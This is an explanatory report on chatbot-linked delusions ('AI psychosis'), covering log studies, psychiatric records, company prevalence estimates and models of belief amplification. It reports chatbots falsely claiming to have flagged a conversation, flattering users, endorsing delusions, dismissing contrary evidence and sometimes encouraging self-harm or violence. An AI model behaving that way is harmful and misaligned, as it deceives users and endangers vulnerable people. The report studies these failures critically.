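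Chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same logs, still found a gap when every message counted equally, with rates of 28.6% for chatbots and 15.3% for users. Part of the gap may come from length, because a long reply has more room for a delusional claim than a short question, and ChatGPT wrote more than ten words for every word Brooks wrote.

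The preprint by Moore and colleagues classes more than 80% of chatbot messages as sycophantic in one place and more than 70% in another. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use the lower figure in their online summary of the published version. Even the lower figure should be interpreted carefully, because the category includes any reply that restates what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. In a more worrying pattern, the chatbot would restate a user's remark, extend it, and then tell the user that the result was unique and had enormous implications.

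Outright dismissal of contrary evidence was much rarer, at 2.7% of chatbot messages. Moore nevertheless named it among the chatbots' typical faults in a Stanford University article (2026). Even a rare reply can matter a great deal if it comes when the user is having doubts. When one participant presented articles and friends' views that contradicted the chatbot's claims of sentience, the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

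Steven Adler read the Brooks transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to Fortune. ChatGPT could not do this. A user who believes that the chatbot has already reported the conversation has less reason to contact the company. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet Wilkins reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that he began to doubt his own expertise as he read, and Brooks had no such background.

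### Replies to suicidal and violent statements

Two of the researchers checked by hand every user message that the judge had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent.

When users made suicidal statements, chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

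Replies to violent statements were worse. Chatbots encouraged or assisted violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%, according to the published version. One passage in the preprint puts encouragement at 17%, but the preprint's own chart matches the published figures, so the passage probably used the discouragement figure by mistake. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge with her if he still wanted to.

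These percentages describe very few people. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. The hand-checking covered only the users' statements, not the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed 3 of the judge's 10 matches for assisting violence. The exchange about the AI girlfriend shows that the failure happened, but the figure of a third is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

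### How a persona lasts

None of these rates measures drift, because Moore and colleagues averaged each one over a user's whole log. The logs with dates covered 346 to 1,006 days and probably include long stretches of ordinary use. An average of 15.5% could come from delusional messages spread evenly over the log or from a few weeks in which the user wrote little else.

The evidence of change comes instead from the team's summaries of each log. One user began by asking for career advice, moved on to spirituality and romance, and then started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics until the chatbot gave a wrong explanation that led the user to believe they had invented a way to see the future. A third used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

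The mean conversation length was 82 messages, and ten of the 19 users had at least one conversation of more than 1,000. The longest had 5,067. The median was only 14, lowered by four users who each had roughly 450 to 620 conversations, most of them very short. A persona therefore had to persist through some extremely long conversations and also carry over into new ones.

Even one long conversation can outgrow the context window. If messages were as long as those in the test conversation that Nicholls and colleagues used, GPT-4o's window would fill after roughly 500 of them, and by message 1,000 the model could no longer read the beginning. The persona can continue anyway, because the recent replies are in character and the model follows their pattern. Consistent with this, Mehta and colleagues found in their statistical model of the logs that the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages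 on its later ones did the most to sustain delusional content.

A new conversation removes those messages, so some users brought the persona back by pasting in a prompt. One participant, who engaged in sexual role-play with the chatbot, asked it for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. It wrote one describing a woman who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The "spores" that Lopez found on Reddit use the same technique.

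Users' own habits and expectations also sustained the persona. Another participant invented a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that the same chatbot identity was present each time. The exchanges became increasingly ritualised, and the user came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. A greeting like this is a poor test of identity because a model tends to continue in whatever manner the user opens with, so a fitting answer is likely whether or not anything has carried over. Moore and colleagues found that several participants used rituals and coded messages in this way, and that fear of losing "their" chatbot was a consistent theme. They thought this fear seemed to feed delusions about the companies that made the chatbots.

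The role of memory features is harder to determine. An episode of the American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* includes persistent memory among the features that can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. Small blames ChatGPT's memory for her spiral, but the logs can't confirm such explanations. When Moore and colleagues prepared the ChatGPT files, they removed messages that the software hides from the user, including background context that can affect a reply and any saved memories it contained. A persona that seems to return unprompted may therefore have been prompted by text that neither the user nor the researchers could see.

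### Cause and effect

In one analysis, Moore and colleagues took each user message that expressed romantic interest and checked whether the chatbot also expressed it at least once in the next three messages. Their baseline was the chance of finding a behavior at least once in any three messages, calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the share of all messages that show the behavior. The odds that the chatbot expressed romantic interest were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it implied it was sentient were 3.9 times the baseline.

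The paper describes the first result as "7.4x more likely", but 7.4 is an odds ratio. If the baseline chance were 25%, for example, multiplying the odds by 7.4 would raise the chance to about 71%, which is less than three times the baseline.

The baseline also pools all users and conversations. Fifteen of the 19 participants wrote five or more romantic messages, and some spent long periods in romantic role-play where both sides wrote such messages constantly. When one of these users writes a romantic message, the conversation is probably already romantic, so the chatbot would be likely to reply romantically even if that message had no effect. A fairer comparison would use other moments in the same conversation.

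In the second analysis, the team tested whether some kinds of message come before longer conversations. For each code, they used a regression to predict the logarithm of the number of messages remaining from whether the current message had the code and how far through the conversation it came. Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted more than twice as many remaining messages. Claims of sentience, claims of false abilities and talk of grand significance also predicted more remaining messages.

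This calculation can't show whether flirtation keeps people talking or long conversations lead to flirtation. The regression adjusts for how far through the conversation a message comes, so the number of messages remaining mostly measures the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, for example, 20 messages remain in a conversation of 40, and 1,000 remain in one of 2,000. The result therefore means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. They might prolong the conversation, people might become romantic only after talking for a long time, or lonely users might both flirt more and talk longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that these topics could "promote or result from" heavy use, but they write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations.

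Mehta and colleagues used the order of messages to get better evidence about cause. They fitted one statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other, and another in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The first fitted the logs much better, so a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. This is evidence against the chatbot merely echoing its user, but they accept that it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. For instance, if someone is becoming manic, a chatbot may turn a vague hint into an explicit delusion a few messages before the user would have stated it anyway.

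The study's largest limitation is that it had no comparison group. Every participant reported harm, and the team selected logs that contained delusions, so the study can't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than others. GPT-4o may also have praised people in 65% of its messages when helping them with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. If so, the praise might still have been dangerous for these 19 people, but it would not explain why they spiralled and others did not.

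It would be unethical to try to produce delusions in people as an experiment, but researchers can test the chatbots instead. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the same logs in *DelusionEval*. To learn more about the users, Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers. They want this to include borderline cases, where someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. Only the companies currently have these cases, which would provide some of the missing comparison.

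## Clinical records and estimates of how common it is

Moore and colleagues could study only people who had already reported harm. Hospital records cover everyone who came for treatment, so teams in Tennessee and Denmark have used them to make rough counts.

### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, and searched the centre's records to count them. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and mid-April 2026.

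The team searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that had nothing to do with AI or whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. This reduced more than 578,000 visits to 187, by 73 patients, as Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, reported. Three raters then read the notes, according to the team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and divided the patients into three groups:

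- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use had made their symptoms worse.
- 17 used chatbots neutrally, for example to look up recipes.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use.

The definition of a case therefore includes a judgement about harm. The raters made that judgement from clinicians' notes, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, or about one in 7,700. Most of the 215,712 may have had neither psychosis nor a chatbot habit, so this figure is not the risk to a person with psychosis who uses a chatbot. The low rate helps explain why John Torous, who told the Harvard Gazette he had expected a wave of patients, never saw one. Vanderbilt averaged one case every six weeks across a large medical centre, so an individual psychiatrist could easily see none.

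Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 8 of 28 (29%) among those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 3 of 17 (18%) among neutral users. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that chatbot use could worsen psychosis in people at high risk of it or in its early stages, when the experience is confusing and they are "hungry for answers".

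A first episode doesn't mean that the chatbot started the illness. The raters classified the chatbot's role using the four categories that Torous and his colleagues proposed. They rated it an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three, so for at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients they did not think the chatbot had set off the symptoms. In the remaining case, Лищук lists the chatbot as a co-author, while Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, lists its role as unclassified.

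The difference between the groups may partly reflect how clinicians take notes. Lee points out that patients in a first episode may have longer intake interviews, and so more chance to mention a chatbot. A passing remark about using a chatbot for recipes is more likely to turn up in the notes of someone who has attended for years. Age could also matter, since the patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger than the others. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* puts the peak age for the onset of psychosis at 18 to 21, and cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans of that age use generative AI for mental health advice.

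Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which they connect with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that connection. More than half of the study period came after the release, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it were growing. The search word "ChatGPT" matched only 15 of the 28 patients, so some of the others may have used a different chatbot.

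### The Danish notes

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, as Petrova described in *AI and mental health* (2026). They searched more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, which they had asked ChatGPT to supply.

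The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, such as a fixation on counting calories. Mania worsened in a few patients. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

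The 11 patients with delusions are about 0.02% of the total, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate. But the Danish team asked only whether chatbot use might have contributed to a problem, and included many kinds of illness. The two rates from records could also be similarly low because both hospital systems miss most cases.

Staff in the Danish service did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and they mentioned chatbots in the notes of only 0.23% of patients. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health. Those surveys covered the general population in Germany and the UK and chatbot users in the United States, so they may be a poor guide to Danish patients. But even if only 2.5% of the patients had used a chatbot, more than nine in ten of those users would have had no mention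 of chatbots in their notes.

Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the 38 cases were "the tip of the iceberg". There are probably more, but nobody can estimate the number by scaling up the 38, because patients and relatives are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble. Østergaard also thinks that notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time partly because staff were more aware of the issue.

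### One patient's two episodes

Danish patient privacy law limits what researchers can publish from such notes. Case reports can describe the course of an illness, which counts leave out. Østergaard has heard from many chatbot users and their relatives since 2023, and wants clinicians to document such cases with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first such reports, *You’re Not Crazy*, and had access to the patient's chat logs.

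Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. She had never had psychosis or mania, and she understood how language models worked. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

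She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

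Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She resumed using ChatGPT and named it Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She needed another three days in hospital.

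The logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the belief before the first admission, although Ms. A had supplied its central idea. The second episode is harder to interpret because she relapsed after ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Before both episodes she was losing sleep, taking the stimulant and using the chatbot, and before the relapse she had also stopped the antipsychotic. Pierre and colleagues present the case as evidence that psychosis can newly emerge "in the setting of" chatbot use, a phrase that leaves open which of these factors mattered most.

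### The companies' estimates

AI companies can look for warning signs in users who never see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that 0.07% of that is about 560,000 people. The weekly totals can't be added together because the same person may show signs for many weeks.

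To get the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs, checked them with clinicians and used a detection system to look for matching conversations. The company warns that such a system can't find a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms. When real cases are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000, for instance, would add about 400,000 people to the estimate. OpenAI calls the figure an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods improve.

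The estimate also came after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so it can't show how common these signs were in the spring of 2025. And it includes everyone who showed these signs, whether ChatGPT encouraged their beliefs or told them to see a doctor.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured the chatbot's side of the conversation. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for "reality distortion potential", the potential to give the user false beliefs about the world.

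About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) counted as severe, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or provided fabricated information. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED". The rate of endorsed delusions may be lower than 0.076%, because the definition could also cover an invented fact given to someone with no unusual beliefs.

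Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of severe counts as agreement even if the human chose moderate. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the study's measures. Because the sample is so large, these errors probably matter much more than chance variation.

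The estimates from the records and the companies differ in nearly every respect:

| Source | Who or what it counts | Rate | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric News, on Vanderbilt | Mental health patients whose psychosis a chatbot worsened, over 40 months | 0.013% | Three people reading notes |
| Petrova, on Denmark | Psychiatric patients whose delusions a chatbot may have worsened, over 33 months | 0.02% | Two people reading notes |
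| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, in one week | 0.07% | A detection system |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up | 0.076% | Language models |

The two companies' figures are almost identical only by coincidence, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure would include a user with psychosis whom the chatbot answers well, while Anthropic's would not. OpenAI's is also a share of weekly users, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week and the severe conversations were spread at random, about 0.76% of users would have at least one severe conversation that week. If a few users accounted for most of the severe conversations, that share would be far smaller.

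### Causing, worsening, shaping and accompanying

People had delusions long before chatbots existed, so a count of deluded users is hard to interpret without a base rate, the number who would have delusions anyway. Suppose one ChatGPT user in 300 had a psychotic illness, and a fifth of those people wrote something in a given week that revealed it. OpenAI would get its figure of 0.07% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

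A chatbot could be connected with a delusion in four ways, which differ in what would have happened without it:

- If the chatbot caused the delusion, the person would not have become deluded.
- If it worsened the delusion, the person would still have had it, but with less conviction, for less time or with less harm.
- If it shaped the content, the person would have been just as ill but would have believed something else.
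- If it merely accompanied the delusion, the illness would have taken the same course.

The distinction between causing psychosis and worsening it is blurry. Psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability, according to Michigan Medicine. If a chatbot was the trigger, the same person might otherwise have become ill a year later after a different trigger.

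The Vanderbilt raters' categories partly follow these distinctions, but a clinician's note can't record what would have happened without the chatbot. Lee reports that Sheffield acknowledges the study cannot show whether AI use causes or worsens psychosis. Her remark that patients are "hungry for answers" suggests the reverse, that people turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use are another reason for caution, since AI may enter a delusion as radios and satellites did.

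More careful questioning by doctors would help only partly. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Even with a full history, there may be several causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

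Researchers could start by establishing whether heavy chatbot use or illness came first. They could follow several thousand young people at high risk of psychosis and record their symptoms, sleep, drug use and, with consent, their chats before anyone fell ill. If heavy chatbot use usually began after changes in sleep and thinking, the illness was probably driving the use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a related project with Stanford, which would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. Neither design could fully rule out a separate cause, such as a bereavement, that led to both the illness and the chatbot use.

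A randomised trial could at least show whether chatbots make existing delusions worse. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of patients who already use a chatbot to a version that questions delusional claims and interrupts very long conversations. If those patients relapsed less often or held their beliefs less firmly than the other patients, the ordinary version must have been making delusions worse. According to Petrova, Østergaard has proposed similar controlled experiments.

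Testing whether chatbots cause new illness would be harder, because such cases seem to be rare. Researchers could compare the number of first episodes among users and non-users before and after a change whose timing users do not choose, such as the release of a new model. If chatbots cause psychosis, first episodes should become more common among users, but if they only shape its content, the number should stay the same while more of the delusions involve AI. Vanderbilt's raters found only three catalyst cases in more than three years, so such a study might need the health records of a whole country. Clinicians would first have to start asking every patient about chatbots.

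## Models of how user and chatbot reinforce each other

Clinical records cannot show what a patient would have believed without the chatbot. Several research groups have therefore described how a chatbot could strengthen a false belief and worked out what should happen if their explanations are right.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed an account that several later papers build on. They call it bidirectional belief amplification. One of their examples begins with a user whose team did not invite them to lunch, and who asks the chatbot whether the team is excluding them. The loop would then run as follows:

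1. The user's suspicion enters the context window. Post-training has rewarded agreement, so the reply tends to treat the suspicion as reasonable.
2. The user takes the reply as the opinion of a well-informed outsider and becomes more confident. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, and chatbots sound fluent and sure whether or not they are right.
3. The user's next message goes further, perhaps claiming that the team has been plotting for months. That message shapes the next reply, and the cycle repeats from a higher level of suspicion.

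The user's attachment to the chatbot can grow in the same way. Someone who feels understood may trust the replies more and spend less time with people who would disagree. Isolation can therefore be both a cause and a result of the loop.

But mutual influence leads to a full spiral only if the chatbot's replies keep adding appreciably to the user's confidence. If each round added half as much confidence as the one before, the user's confidence would soon level off.

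To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another playing the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.374), and the user's effect on the chatbot was slightly larger (0.450). But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be and given the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that two language models can influence each other in this way, but not how a person would respond or whether a chatbot would take on such a persona without instructions. In real chat logs, Mehta and colleagues found that the user's effect on the chatbot was stronger at first than the chatbot's effect on the user, but faded more quickly.

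### The comparison with shared delusion

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share. In the classic form, a person with psychosis (the inducer) passes a delusion to a close companion who is not otherwise psychotic. The main diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder.

The comparison with *folie à deux* helps explain how a chatbot user with no psychotic illness could come to hold a delusion. In *folie à deux*, a person without such an illness adopts the delusion of someone close to them while having little contact with anyone else. The comparison also suggests that time away from the chatbot could help, because the person who adopted the delusion often gives it up after the two are separated. Some chatbot users' conviction likewise weakens when they take a break.

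The comparison fails because neither the chatbot nor the user fits the role of inducer. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that a chatbot is not psychotic and has no delusion to pass on, which makes the comparison "more figurative than accurate". The user doesn't fit the role either. Ms. A, the patient who believed she could reach her dead brother, brought that idea to ChatGPT herself, but she was also the one who became ill. A human inducer also keeps believing the delusion between conversations, whereas a chatbot returns to its default persona when it no longer has the earlier text.

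Dohnány and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. When they say a chatbot has a "belief," they mean only that it can play a character who has beliefs. Augustin and colleagues use the comparison as a metaphor for two parties drifting away from reality with nobody to correct them. Neither version of the comparison shows how much a user's confidence should rise with each reply, which has to be calculated.

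### Why repeated agreement is persuasive

Bayes' rule gives how far evidence should shift a belief. The user starts with the odds that an idea is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the idea were true than if it were false.

Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and believes the chatbot is three times as likely to affirm the idea if it is true as if it is false. One affirmation raises the odds to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Five affirmations multiply the original odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 71%, and ten raise it to 99.8%.

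| Affirmations | User treats each one as new evidence | User treats them all as one opinion | User knows the chatbot always affirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 3% | 1% |

The result in the second column depends on the assumption that the affirmations are independent. Ten experts who each checked the idea separately would provide strong evidence, but one expert repeating the same opinion ten times would not. A chatbot in a long conversation is much closer to the single expert, because its earlier replies are part of the input for each new one. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and the reassurances he received may together have been little stronger as evidence than the first one alone.

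In the last column, the chatbot would affirm the idea whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's belief does not change.

Users are less protected if they know that chatbots flatter people but underestimate how much. Suppose a user thinks the chatbot affirms every true idea and 80% of false ones, when it really affirms everything. Each affirmation multiplies the user's odds that an idea is true by 1.25, so ten affirmations raise their confidence in it from 1% to 9%, and thirty raise it to 89%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which users subtract the flattery they expect from the advice they get. If the chatbot flatters them more than they expected, they count the excess as evidence for their own view.

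### Simulated conversations with an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations on this principle. Their user is an "ideal Bayesian" who applies Bayes' rule perfectly, with no wishful thinking. The user is trying to decide between two answers to a question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. The conversation lasts 100 rounds, each with four steps:

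1. The user voices one of the answers. The more strongly they believe an answer, the more often they voice it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true answer and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability called π, it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the answer the user just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
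4. The user updates their belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer. Reaching that level takes 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%).

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. Spirals were significantly more common even when π was 0.1, and they happened in half of the conversations when π was 1. The researchers cite an estimate that π is 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models, but that estimate comes from medical and mathematical questions, which may be a poor guide to conversations about a user's private theory.

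A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than one that made up what the user wanted to hear, so invented facts were only part of the problem.

**If the chatbot may state only true facts**, spirals become less common but still occur. The chatbot can choose which of its two facts to report, so a fully sycophantic one can truthfully support a user's false statement whenever at least one fact favours it. This is the case in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would support the statement in 40%. Once the user states the false answer in nearly every round, most of the true facts they hear support it.

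**If the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic**, spirals become much rarer. This user starts with no idea how large π is and estimates it from the replies. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but they declined above that because constant agreement is easy to notice. Also restricting the chatbot to true statements did not remove the risk. For informed users, the truthful chatbot was more misleading than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

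The remaining risk for informed users is small, however. Their assumptions match how the simulated chatbot works, so by Bayes' rule, when they are 99% sure, they should be wrong at most 1% of the time. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, they can become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very small increase is dangerous when a billion people use chatbots. This is a good reason for companies to reduce sycophancy, but in this model a warning removes most of the danger.

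The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" can also mislead, because the uninformed user calculates perfectly but starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The 50% starting point affects the result too. A user who gave the false answer a 1% chance would rarely voice it, so the chatbot would mostly affirm the true one. In the earlier example, an unlikely idea could take over only because the chatbot affirmed it every time.

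The simulated chatbot also supports whatever the user has just said, including a doubt, whereas ChatGPT reassured Brooks and defended the theory he was questioning. The model leaves out a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest influence in real logs. An ideal Bayesian will always change their mind given enough evidence, so the model can explain how someone becomes very confident, but not why a delusion resists evidence.

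### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a related model in an experiment. In their model, the chatbot gives examples that would be expected if the user's idea were right, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. They prove that each user becomes more certain of something, but the average belief across many users does not change. If everyone starts by giving a wrong idea a 10% chance, about one person in ten will end up convinced of it.

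In their experiment, which used a classic puzzle, 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and then received more sequences from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, the sequence fits both rules, so the wrong guess looks confirmed.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
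|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot told to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the rate with ordinary GPT-5.1. The choice of examples may therefore have mattered more than praise.

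The experiment supports the second step of the loop, in which a reply raises the user's confidence. It provides little evidence about whether confident users then make more extreme claims. The typical participant finished a number puzzle in about five minutes and had no personal stake in the answer.

### The amplification spiral

The mathematical models treat a reply as a piece of evidence for or against an idea, but a chatbot can also add to the idea. Augustin and colleagues emphasise this in their paper of June 2026, which Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, covered for the technology site Futurism. The headline is bolder than the paper, which offers a hypothesis. It proposes that sycophancy combines with two other features of chatbots to form an "amplification spiral":

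- Linguistic alignment means that the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. This can build trust even when the chatbot does not agree with the user.
- Hyperpersonalized generation means that it creates new material from the user's own history and ideas.

A case from press reports clearly shows the difference between sycophancy and hyperpersonalized generation. A user asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. A merely sycophantic reply would have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious. ChatGPT instead claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which gave him new things to believe. Replies like this could make the feedback loop escalate. A chatbot can also continue for as long as the user does, whereas a friend would eventually get tired or annoyed.

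Augustin and colleagues think the spiral may affect two groups differently. People with an existing psychotic illness may already tend to jump to conclusions from little evidence, and the chatbot would reinforce this tendency. For previously healthy people, Augustin and colleagues consider conspiracy beliefs and cults a better comparison than schizophrenia.

Each of the three features has separate evidence behind it, but Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that there is none yet that they combine in this way. Their account also does not explain why so few users are affected. Popular chatbots tend to have all three features, so a good test would have to change one at a time, for example by making a chatbot less agreeable without changing how it uses personal details.

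### Warnings, isolation and long conversations

The accounts make different predictions about warnings. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, warning users about sycophancy helps a lot, especially when the flattery is blatant. If Augustin and colleagues are right, a warning should help less, because the chatbot would still sound like the user and build on the user's life story. Dohnány and colleagues also expect emotional attachment to make users less sceptical.

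The limited evidence favours the more pessimistic view. Brooks and Torres both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, yet their spirals continued. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, but others did not mind. One participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Simulated users who are ideal Bayesians would discount the flattery, so a warning may help real people less. A direct test would warn a random half of users and compare the two groups' later beliefs.

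All the accounts imply that isolation makes a spiral more likely, because an isolated user has fewer independent sources of evidence. Suppose the user in the earlier example consults an expert who is 50 times more likely to reject the idea if it is false than if it is true. After five affirmations, the expert's rejection would lower the user's confidence from 71% to 5%, but after ten, it would lower it only from 99.8% to 92%.

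By this calculation, Brooks should have been impossible to persuade after three weeks, but he gave up his theory soon after Gemini rejected it. Gemini's rejection may have led him to doubt Lawrence as well as the theory. Once a user decides that a chatbot would have affirmed anything, none of its earlier affirmations count as evidence. Contact with other people may therefore help most when it gives the user a reason to distrust the chatbot.

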